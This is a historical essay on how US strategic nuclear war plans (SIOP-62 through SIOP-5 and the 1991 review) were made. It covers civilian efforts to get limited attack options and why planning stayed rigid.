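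Kaysen wanted the weapons to explode in the air wherever possible, to reduce fallout. He estimated that the first wave would kill fewer than a million people in the Soviet Union, and probably not much more than 500,000. The Joint Chiefs' Berlin report estimated about 80 million deaths from an attack by the alert force. After Kaysen's first wave, the United States would tell Khrushchev that it would concentrate on military targets unless he attacked American cities, and would hold back most of its force if he accepted its terms.

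The allowance for losses is a serious weakness in the numbers. If a quarter of the 55 bombers fail, 41 are left on average, but nobody can choose which ones fail. If the 14 spare bombers follow others on 14 of the 41 routes, and each bomber independently has a 75 percent chance of success, about 33 routes would succeed on average. The chance that all 41 would succeed is roughly 1 in 6,000. A demand for near certainty would have made Kaysen's attack larger, as it had made SIOP-62 large. Sending four bombers along every route would raise the chance of complete success to 85 percent, but this would take 164 bombers, and Kaysen warned that so many aircraft would probably give the attack away.

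He also assumed that the Soviet Union had at most eight intercontinental missile sites, but the United States could then target only four of them. Another 25 aiming points, mostly near the western Soviet border, were for missiles that threatened Europe. He left these to a second wave, or to the threat of an attack on Soviet cities. If either had failed, America's allies would have carried much of the risk.

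Kaysen acknowledged that if only a few Soviet megatons reached American cities, they could kill between 5 and 13 million people, because large weapons could nearly wipe out New York and Chicago. "In thermonuclear warfare, people are easy to kill," he wrote. He admitted that the idea needed careful study and could produce a wide range of results. But he thought the president might have to choose between this attack and SIOP-62, rather than between this attack and no attack.

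That comparison favors the smaller attack, but it leaves out how having a less terrible option might affect a president's decision to go to war. In a crisis over Berlin, a president who would never order SIOP-62 might be tempted by a plan predicted to cause fewer than a million Soviet deaths, and if it went wrong he could still end up in an all-out war. The case for preparing the smaller attack is strongest if a president would otherwise use the full plan.

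### Who called the plan "rigid"

The 7 September summary of Kaysen's memorandum that Taylor received calls SIOP-62 "a rigid, all-purpose plan". The National Security Archive identifies the summary's writer, W.Y.S., as Major William Y. Smith.

Smith was summarizing a memorandum by Kaysen. The original, which the JFK Library's *Staff memoranda* (1961) lists under Kaysen's name, refers to the plan's "rigidity" and calls it "actually an all-purpose plan", so the phrase in the summary reflects Kaysen's judgment, not a second critic's. Smith also gave a shorter recovery time after a false alarm. He put it at at least about three hours, while Kaysen wrote that bombers would need eight hours on the ground. The "3" may be a misreading of "8" made when Kaysen's report was transcribed for the summary.

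### Lemnitzer's briefing for Kennedy

Taylor sent Kaysen's memorandum to Lemnitzer on 6 September and asked for comments. A week later Lemnitzer briefed Kennedy on SIOP-62 and defended it as a plan to be carried out as a whole. Some of the briefing sounds like an answer to Kaysen, but Lemnitzer did not need the memorandum to anticipate these objections, since the briefing's argument for simplicity repeats parts of the June reply to McNamara almost word for word.

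Lemnitzer told Kennedy that each part of the attack depended on the others, that withheld weapons might not survive and that nobody could quickly rework the plan after the order was given. He then considered attacking only military targets. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff text, about 800 of some 1,000 aiming points were already military, and many were close to cities, so Soviet leaders might be unable to tell this attack from a total one, even if the United States told them it was limited. Lemnitzer added that it would still kill or injure many millions of people, so avoiding direct attacks on cities had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure".

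Lemnitzer's argument is a good one against simply removing cities from SIOP-62, since four-fifths of the aiming points would remain. But it does not rebut Kaysen's proposal for a separate attack with 88 aiming points, about a ninth of Lemnitzer's 800. Kaysen had chosen his targets to avoid a general assault on Soviet military power. Lemnitzer had shown that the existing plan could not produce a limited war, which was a reason not to alter it but also a reason to write another plan.

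Lemnitzer also doubted that sending more weapons against military targets would do much to protect the United States. The plan already gave a very high assurance of success against known nuclear threats, and some Soviet weapons would get through even if the United States struck first. WSEG-50 had reached a similar conclusion, but used it to argue for depending less on strategic weapons in local conflicts, while Lemnitzer used it to defend an attack on both cities and military targets.

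He said that damage to the United States would depend most on whether it struck first or retaliated. Kaysen objected that SIOP-62 would waste the advantage of striking first, because so many bombers fighting their way through Soviet air defenses would give warning before most of their weapons arrived.

The published text of the briefing contains Lemnitzer's remarks but no response from Kennedy. In October, the Joint Chiefs asked for five attack options in their guidance for SIOP-63, which suggests that the administration wanted to change the plan.

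### Minuteman's groups of fifty

Some of the rigidity came from the equipment. The Air Force was developing Minuteman, an intercontinental missile that the National Security Archive's *Launch Warning Nuclear Strategy Its Insider Critics* (2019) describes as the embodiment of a force that could launch within minutes. Crews could launch the 50 missiles in each squadron only as a group, so a president who wanted to spare one target might have to hold back the other 49 missiles too.

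Pentagon officials were asking about Minuteman's design before McNamara took office. Rubel wrote to the Air Force about it in November 1960, the month before the Joint Chiefs approved SIOP-62. McNamara took up the missile's flexibility in April 1961, and in July the Air Force set up a committee under James Fletcher, an engineer from industry. Its members included Rathjens and Scoville, who had gone to Omaha with Kistiakowsky. The committee reported on 27 September, two weeks after Kennedy's briefing.

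The committee acknowledged in its report, held in Air Force Systems Command's *Fletcher Committee* file, that the planned force of 600 missiles already had some flexibility, since commanders could hold back any number of the 12 groups. The members presumed that this was not enough for current strategy and recommended selective launch, the ability to fire a single missile or any chosen group. They thought the greatest danger in any conflict was escalation to a full nuclear exchange, and pointed to Korea as a war in which both sides had tacitly accepted limits.

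They also saw a use for firing many missiles together, because missiles that arrived within 30 seconds of one another could overwhelm a missile defense. Coordinating such an attack from scattered control points might be impossible after a Soviet strike. The existing design only let commanders fire a whole group at once, an option they would keep with selective launch.

The committee examined several ways to change the system:

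| System | Targets per missile | Selective launch | When the Air Force could install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing/Bower | Several | The most flexible | Fifth wing |
| SIN-TWO and SIN-SIX | Two or six | Much better than the existing design | Main features in the first wing, the rest by the second |
| STL #4 | Two | 64 options | Third wing |

The Air Force was due to have its first Minuteman ready in July 1962 and to activate the first wing, made up of several squadrons, a year later. Another wing would follow every three months. A major change could take two years to design, test and install. The most flexible system would therefore not have been ready for the first four wings, and the committee had no estimate of how long it would take to fit it to them later. The committee recommended the SIN equipment, mainly because it gave the best protection against an accidental launch, and secondarily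 because it improved flexibility.

The committee observed in its discussion of safety that machines apparently took longer to change than human procedures, and this was also true of target selection. The Joint Chiefs could give the planning staff new guidance for SIOP-63 and get another plan in months, but a missile crew could not carry out an order its equipment did not allow, whether it came from the staff or the president.

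The committee thought all its proposed safety features could have been included two or three years earlier, when the Air Force was designing the missile. SAC had contributed to the design, but its requests were quite different from those the Pentagon's civilian officials and the president's scientific advisers would have made. To avoid the same problem in future, the committee wanted these officials involved from the start and recommended building spare capacity into the critical parts of new weapons.

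More flexible missiles would also need a control system that could make use of them. The committee suspected that SAC's main command network could send only simple orders to carry out plans written in advance. Its members were unsure whether the Air Force planned to let the network send any other kind of order, or how anyone could choose sensibly among so many combinations of weapons and targets.

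## Whether later plans gave officials real choices

The Joint Chiefs' guidance for SIOP-63 reached Omaha on 30 October 1961, three months later than the planning staff had wanted. It was much more detailed than the instructions for SIOP-62, and it changed the meaning of an option from a launch timetable to a choice of what to attack. The 16 options in the original SIOP-62 had differed in how long the forces had to prepare.

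### Three tasks and five options

The guidance divided the targets into three tasks, which Strategic Air Command's history of the plan describes:

- Task I covered Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces. It left out national military headquarters, and planners had to do as little damage to people and industry as they could.
- Task II covered other military targets outside major cities, such as tactical air bases and transportation.
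- Task III covered military targets inside cities, government control centers, and the industries that mattered most to the war effort.

The president could combine the tasks in five ways. "Tactical warning" meant that the United States had detected an attack already under way.

| Option | Circumstances | Attack | Forces held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | US preemption | Task I | Those for Tasks II and III |
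| II | US preemption | Tasks I and II | Those for Task III |
| III | Tactical warning | Task I | Those for Tasks II and III |
| IV | Tactical warning | Tasks I and II | Those for Task III |
| V | Tactical warning | All three tasks | None |

Under any option, the president could also spare China or any of the communist satellite countries. SIOP-62 had allowed some of this, but only because the planners had added it themselves.

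Planners gave some of the five options priority over others. They assigned forces to Option III last, because the Joint Chiefs thought it unlikely to be used and Lemnitzer doubted it ever would be. When the options made conflicting demands on the same forces, planners had to favor Option V, the all-out attack. If a bomber could take a good route to a steelworks in Option V or to an airfield in Option IV, but not both, they had to choose the route to the steelworks.

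The damage requirements were still high, including the 90 percent expectation of severe damage to enemy nuclear forces. Planners also had to give Task III enough weapons to do "significant damage" to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. This floor space requirement determined only the size of the force, and planners could aim the weapons at other targets.

The Joint Chiefs set no upper limit on damage. Planners could lower the required level if the forces could not reach it, and raise it for some targets if the forces could do more. General Decker had asked in January 1961 whether a smaller attack would achieve the same purpose. The new guidance still did not require anyone to answer his question, because the staff had to achieve as much as possible with the available forces.

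### What the 4,000 courses of action were

The finished plan took effect on 1 August 1962, with 1,991 bombers and missiles carrying 3,419 weapons. According to the planning staff's history, which Burr quotes, the plan allowed up to "4,000 different courses of action".

A few yes-or-no choices are enough to produce such a number. For each of the five options, commanders could use the whole force or only the alert force, and could include or leave out the forces of the regional commands, which makes 20 combinations. If the president could also decide separately whether to attack each of eight countries, those decisions could be combined in 256 ways, giving 5,120 courses of action in all. The staff presumably counted differently, but it must have multiplied choices in a similar way.

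Most of these courses would have looked nearly identical from Moscow. In the invented count, 256 of them are Option V with the whole force, and they differ only in which of the eight smaller target countries are spared. That difference would have mattered enormously to the people living there. But every course that included the Soviet Union began with an attack on all its known nuclear forces, and officials could not choose to fire only ten weapons.

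In 1969 the smallest of the main options, a preemptive strike on nuclear forces, used about 1,750 weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018). It also cites estimates of Soviet deaths from the early 1960s. A strike without warning on cities and military targets would kill 70 million people, and a strike on military targets alone, with weapons that burst on the ground, would kill 55 million. By these estimates, sparing the cities would have saved fewer than one in four of those who would otherwise have died. Air bursts would have reduced the fallout and probably the deaths.

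McNamara wanted the options partly so that the United States could hold Soviet cities hostage during a war. That required a reserve that would survive, and SIOP-63 provided very little. If the United States struck first and destroyed enough of the Soviet nuclear forces, it could hold back some alert bombers assigned to cities, along with some of the first aircraft to become ready afterwards. Planners needed every missile for the opening attack, so the reserve consisted of bombers, which needed bases that Soviet missiles could hit.

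The planning staff also doubted that Washington could still direct the forces during a nuclear war. Its historian thought that such a war would probably leave centralized control "seriously degraded if not completely destroyed", because communications were so vulnerable. Admiral Johnson, who succeeded Admiral Parker as deputy director, agreed that communications were weak but noted that the services were trying to protect them. If the doubts were right, a president could choose among the five options before the first explosions but might not be able to use the reserve afterwards. The staff noted that nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would spare American cities in response to American restraint.

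### How McNamara approved the plan

Officials in Washington saw much more of SIOP-63 before approving it than they had of SIOP-62. The Joint Chiefs received briefings from their liaison group as the work went on, and advance copies of the plan before they went to Omaha. They approved it without changes on 19 June 1962, after two days of briefings, and McNamara heard a presentation the next day.

On 19 June two of McNamara's aides, Fred Payne and Alain Enthoven, had advised him on how to respond. They wrote that since the planners had followed the guidance, "there will be no need for disapproval", and that he could ask for changes in the regular updates. According to an editorial note by the Office of the Historian, which quotes this memorandum, McNamara asked at the briefing for tables showing, for each option, the number of weapons, their total yield, the expected damage, the Soviet forces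 that would survive and the casualties. Analysts were to produce these estimates through war games by 1 October.

The plan took effect two months before that deadline. McNamara had received the options he asked for and had probably seen some figures for them, but he evidently lacked a full comparison of their likely effects. Payne and Enthoven checked whether the staff had followed its instructions. Kistiakowsky had checked SIOP-62 the same way, and the method has the same weakness here. Still, McNamara knew which numbers to ask for, and he appointed Enthoven, a civilian, to represent him in producing them.

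Any larger changes would have to come in the next plan, SIOP-64. In November 1962 the Joint Chiefs sent McNamara their guidance for it and called the changes "minor in nature". They thought a significant departure from SIOP-63 was neither necessary nor desirable. McNamara later told the writer Deborah Shapley that he and the president could have cut back the options in a crisis, but conceded that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives". Improvising a smaller attack would have been risky for the reasons the Joint Chiefs gave in 1961.

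### The Joint Staff's review of 1964

Senior defense officials met at SAC headquarters in October 1963 and asked for a review of the guidance. Maxwell Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, circulated the result in June 1964. The Joint Staff kept the five options and defended having a separate one for cities. Its officers wrote that if every option included cities, the United States would lose "any selectivity" and might automatically bring about the destruction of its own cities.

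By this time a president could attack the Soviet Union or China without attacking the other, and could spare Albania, Bulgaria and Romania. Shoup had asked for something like this in 1961. The reserve had improved too, mainly because the United States had bought new missiles. By May 1964, 208 Polaris and 488 Minuteman missiles were on alert, and the guidance now called for a "secure retaliatory force" to attack cities.

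The guidance raised the expected damage requirement to 95 percent for the most urgent nuclear targets and kept it at 90 percent for most others. By York's rule, going from 90 to 95 percent takes 30 percent more weapons. The Joint Staff acknowledged that requiring such high damage might not be an economical use of force and recommended more specific instructions, but it did not propose abandoning the high figures.

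It also examined what it would take to destroy the Soviet Union and China as "viable" societies. For the Soviet Union, it judged the existing goal of destroying 70 percent of industrial floor space to be enough. China was harder because 84 percent of its people lived in the countryside. Killing 30 percent of the population would have meant 212 million deaths, and even an attack that killed everyone in every Chinese city would have reached only about half that number.

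The Joint Staff's solution was to relax the standard. It suggested attacking 30 cities instead of 50, destroying half the industrial floor space instead of 70 percent, and killing 30 percent of the urban population. By the review's population figures, that last goal comes to about 34 million people at most, less than a sixth of the 212 million. The Joint Staff concluded that China would then "no longer be a viable nation". The officers had changed the definition of that phrase after seeing how many weapons the stricter one would take, although it sounds like a finding about how societies collapse.

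The reviewers discussed percentages and the order of targets in some detail, but not the number of weapons in each option. Taylor thought the order needed more study, and the National Security Archive found no record of what McNamara decided.

### Kissinger's search for smaller attacks

On 27 January 1969, a week after taking office, Richard Nixon went to the Pentagon for a briefing on SIOP-4, a descendant of SIOP-63. Burr (2005), in *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*, reports that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were startled. They did not believe that any president would use such large attacks in a crisis over Europe, the Middle East or Asia, so threatening them would not help. A 1971 government study gave the size of each option:

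| Attack | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptive, on nuclear forces | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive, on nuclear and other military forces | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive, on all targets | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory, on nuclear and other military forces | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory, on all targets | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The smallest attack a president could choose would have used more than three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. That was about as many as in all of SIOP-62, though many were now smaller warheads, carried several at a time by new missiles. An attack on China alone would have used about 600 weapons.

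SIOP-63's option to retaliate against nuclear forces alone, which Lemnitzer had expected nobody to use, had also disappeared, and there was a new option for an all-out preemptive attack. By the late 1960s the category of nuclear targets had grown to include the top political and military control centers in Moscow and Beijing, although the president could withhold those strikes. In 1968 State Department officials suggested sparing the two capitals so that the United States would "have someone to talk to".

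Kissinger began asking for smaller options in 1969. The Joint Chiefs had already said in a report that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it, much as Lemnitzer had told Kennedy. In March 1970 Kissinger flew to Omaha to learn more. He was the president's closest adviser on the subject, but the officers who wrote the plan still decided how much of it to show him. General Bruce Holloway, who commanded SAC and directed the planning staff, reported that the briefings had gone well but that "certain aspects of the SIOP" had been "deliberately not gone into".

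The work moved slowly even after the Pentagon took it up. In January 1972 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, appointed a panel under John Foster, his director of research and engineering. The panel proposed three kinds of attack: major, selective and limited. The major attacks were essentially the existing options, and the other two kinds were smaller. Philip Odeen of Kissinger's staff saw a chance to set policy on an issue that "for too long has been out of the President's control". But Laird left office in January 1973, and the next two secretaries each had to examine the proposals.

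Some officials doubted that small attacks would stay small. General John Meyer, Holloway's successor, did not think Soviet leaders would regard an attack with more than a few missiles as limited, particularly in a crisis. State Department policy planners worried that options for small attacks would make American officials overconfident about controlling a nuclear war. Kissinger wrote on their paper that it was good, "though I disagree with much of it". He argued that without smaller options a president might be paralyzed in a crisis. In August 1973 he told a meeting of senior officials that it was "the height of immorality" to have no option except killing 80 million people.

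Meyer's objection was hard to answer because it concerned Soviet leaders' judgment. A 1974 CIA study concluded that the Soviet Union might develop limited nuclear operations for a war in Europe or with China, but was less likely to adopt them for intercontinental attacks. It gave little support to Kissinger's belief that Soviet leaders would look for excuses not to escalate.

Nixon signed the new policy on 17 January 1974. It ordered a wide range of limited options, and in April the secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, issued more detailed guidance. He set out requirements for the major and selective attacks but described the limited attacks only in general terms. Burr suggests this may be because plausible limited attacks were hard to design. Much of the older approach survived in the major attacks. Planners had to damage about 70 percent of the enemy's war-supporting economy, and the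 expectation of damage could be 90 percent or higher. They still calculated damage from blast alone, without counting fire.

The plan based on this guidance, SIOP-5, took effect on 1 January 1976, almost seven years after Nixon's first briefing and 17 months after he resigned. According to Burr's later account, usable limited options did not arrive until the late 1970s and early 1980s.

### More computers and a longer wait

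In 1960 the Navy estimated that computers did less than 5 percent of SAC's targeting work. By the late 1970s, according to SAC's history of the planning staff for those years, computers performed "virtually all of the calculations" in the plan. SAC had replaced its IBM 7090 with several much larger machines. The staff used one computer complex for target development, missile planning and analysis of the plan, and had to expand it to several times its original capacity for SIOP-5. They used a separate machine to plan the bomber attacks.

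Yet it took longer than before to turn guidance into a plan:

| Plan | Guidance issued or received | Plan in effect | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIOP-62 | August 1960 | 1 April 1961 | 7 to 8 months |
| SIOP-63 | 30 October 1961 | 1 August 1962 | 9 months |
| SIOP-5 | 15 July 1974 | 1 January 1976 | 17½ months |

If anything, the table understates the increase, because the staff had begun studying the ideas behind SIOP-5 well before the formal guidance arrived. Even a routine revision of SIOP-4 took 15 to 18 months to prepare and stayed in force for six months. In its history of 1973 to 1974, Strategic Air Command explains that many steps had to be done in a fixed order, with each almost finished before the next could begin. Planners also had to allow computer time for checking the results. Faster machines could shorten some steps, but the commands still had to say which forces they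 would contribute, and officers still had to meet and agree on strategy.

The staff of 326 could not write SIOP-5 while producing its usual revisions of SIOP-4. It extended one revision for six months as a stopgap and kept the next in force for a full year. A president who wanted a different plan therefore needed time from the same planners who maintained the current one.

The computing itself caused delays. The machines could not do the whole job together, so people had to move results from one to another. Planners found that each expansion of the main complex gave satisfactory response times only briefly before new work filled it. SAC's experts wanted two more large computers for SIOP-5 but could get only one in time. For a revision due in October 1977, they redesigned the entire program for assigning bombers. This took 12 to 15 people working full time, starting 18 months before the revision.

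The extra computing had made a more complicated plan possible. Planners could have used it to finish sooner, but in the 1970s they used it to prepare more options, as the White House had asked. As a result, officials who disliked the plan would have to wait longer to change it.

In January 1976, the Omaha planning staff's second-in-command and SAC's chief of staff wanted a better account of how their process worked, so they formed a team of analysts to document every procedure, manual and automated. The team published a complete study that July. The study was meant to help the staff produce future plans with the resources it expected to have, though it could also have given an outside reviewer the clear account that Kistiakowsky had lacked in 1960.

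### How guidance reached the planners

By the late 1970s, an instruction from the president passed through several offices before it affected the choice of targets, according to *Dynamic Retargeting for U.S. Strategic Forces* (Jackson 1982), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon. The president signed a policy directive. The secretary of defense's office turned it into guidance for using nuclear weapons, and the Joint Chiefs developed that guidance into a plan assigning tasks to the forces. The planning staff used these documents to choose targets, aiming points and weapons. Jackson adds that the process was less rigid than it looks, because the planning staff kept track of the earlier steps and had chances to influence them.

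Jackson worried mainly that planners might add more options than the weapons could hold. Each land-based missile could store only a few targets in its guidance computer. If a missile could store four targets and planners gave it a different one in each of six options, the crew or a control center would have to load new data before launch for two of those options, perhaps during a war. The paperwork for bombers was also bulky, and the material for a single wing of B-52s filled a couple of filing cabinets.

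Some new options avoided this problem. If a limited attack used only strikes already in a larger one, commanders could carry out that part of the existing plan without giving the missiles new targets. An attack on targets outside the plan required new preparation. It was therefore easier to give officials pieces of the big attack than an option designed for a different purpose, such as Kaysen's 1961 plan for a surprise raid. RAND proposed preparing "building blocks", sets of related targets that planners could combine into new options, but someone would still have had to decide in peacetime what went into each block.

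### The civilian review of 1991

Presidents from the 1960s to the 1980s tried to guide target planning to give themselves more choice about the level of destruction. According to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020), however, civilians did not scrutinize the work of the military officers who wrote the plan. Officials reviewed the guidance repeatedly, but they could not learn from those reviews whether a particular airfield belonged on the target list or why it needed three weapons.

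A small team of senior Pentagon civilians finished a review of nuclear targeting in early 1991, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*. The team had little help from the White House or other agencies. The Joint Chiefs endorsed its work and sent it to Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense. As a result, planners removed the targets in Eastern Europe, where communist governments had fallen in 1989. Other changes were due in the next plan that October.

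Meanwhile, General Lee Butler, then the commander of SAC, was personally checking each target and weapon in the plan against the president's directives. He called this his "sanity check" on why each target was to be struck and how many weapons were assigned to it. As SAC's commander he also directed the planning staff, so he had the access that outside officials had lacked. Burke, Decker and Kistiakowsky had asked much the same questions about the plan as a whole 30 years earlier, but they did not have the time or information to ask them about each target.

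The planners still had considerable room for judgment. In a 1991 fact sheet, GAO, the congressional audit office, described four broad categories of targets and noted that the guidance did not assign explicit values or priorities. Planners in Omaha therefore had to compare unlike targets, as SIOP-62's planners had done with omega points. They judged an attack partly by its damage expectancy, which combined the chances that a weapon would arrive, explode and do the required damage. GAO found that they tended to make conservative estimates to be sure of achieving their objectives. As in SIOP-62, this caution added weapons to the plan, and officials who read only the guidance could not tell how many.

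When the Cold War ended, the planning staff's work passed to a new organization at Offutt, US Strategic Command. *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (Nautilus Institute, 2001) found that very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the SIOP. Even fewer understood how planners turned a president's guidance into numbers of warheads and lists of targets. The institute argued that the command used this expertise in studies from 1991 to 1996 to limit the ambitions for disarmament in the 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's reassessment of its nuclear forces. Other officials may have opposed deep cuts for their own reasons, but anyone who favored such cuts had to contend with calculations that few people outside the command could check.
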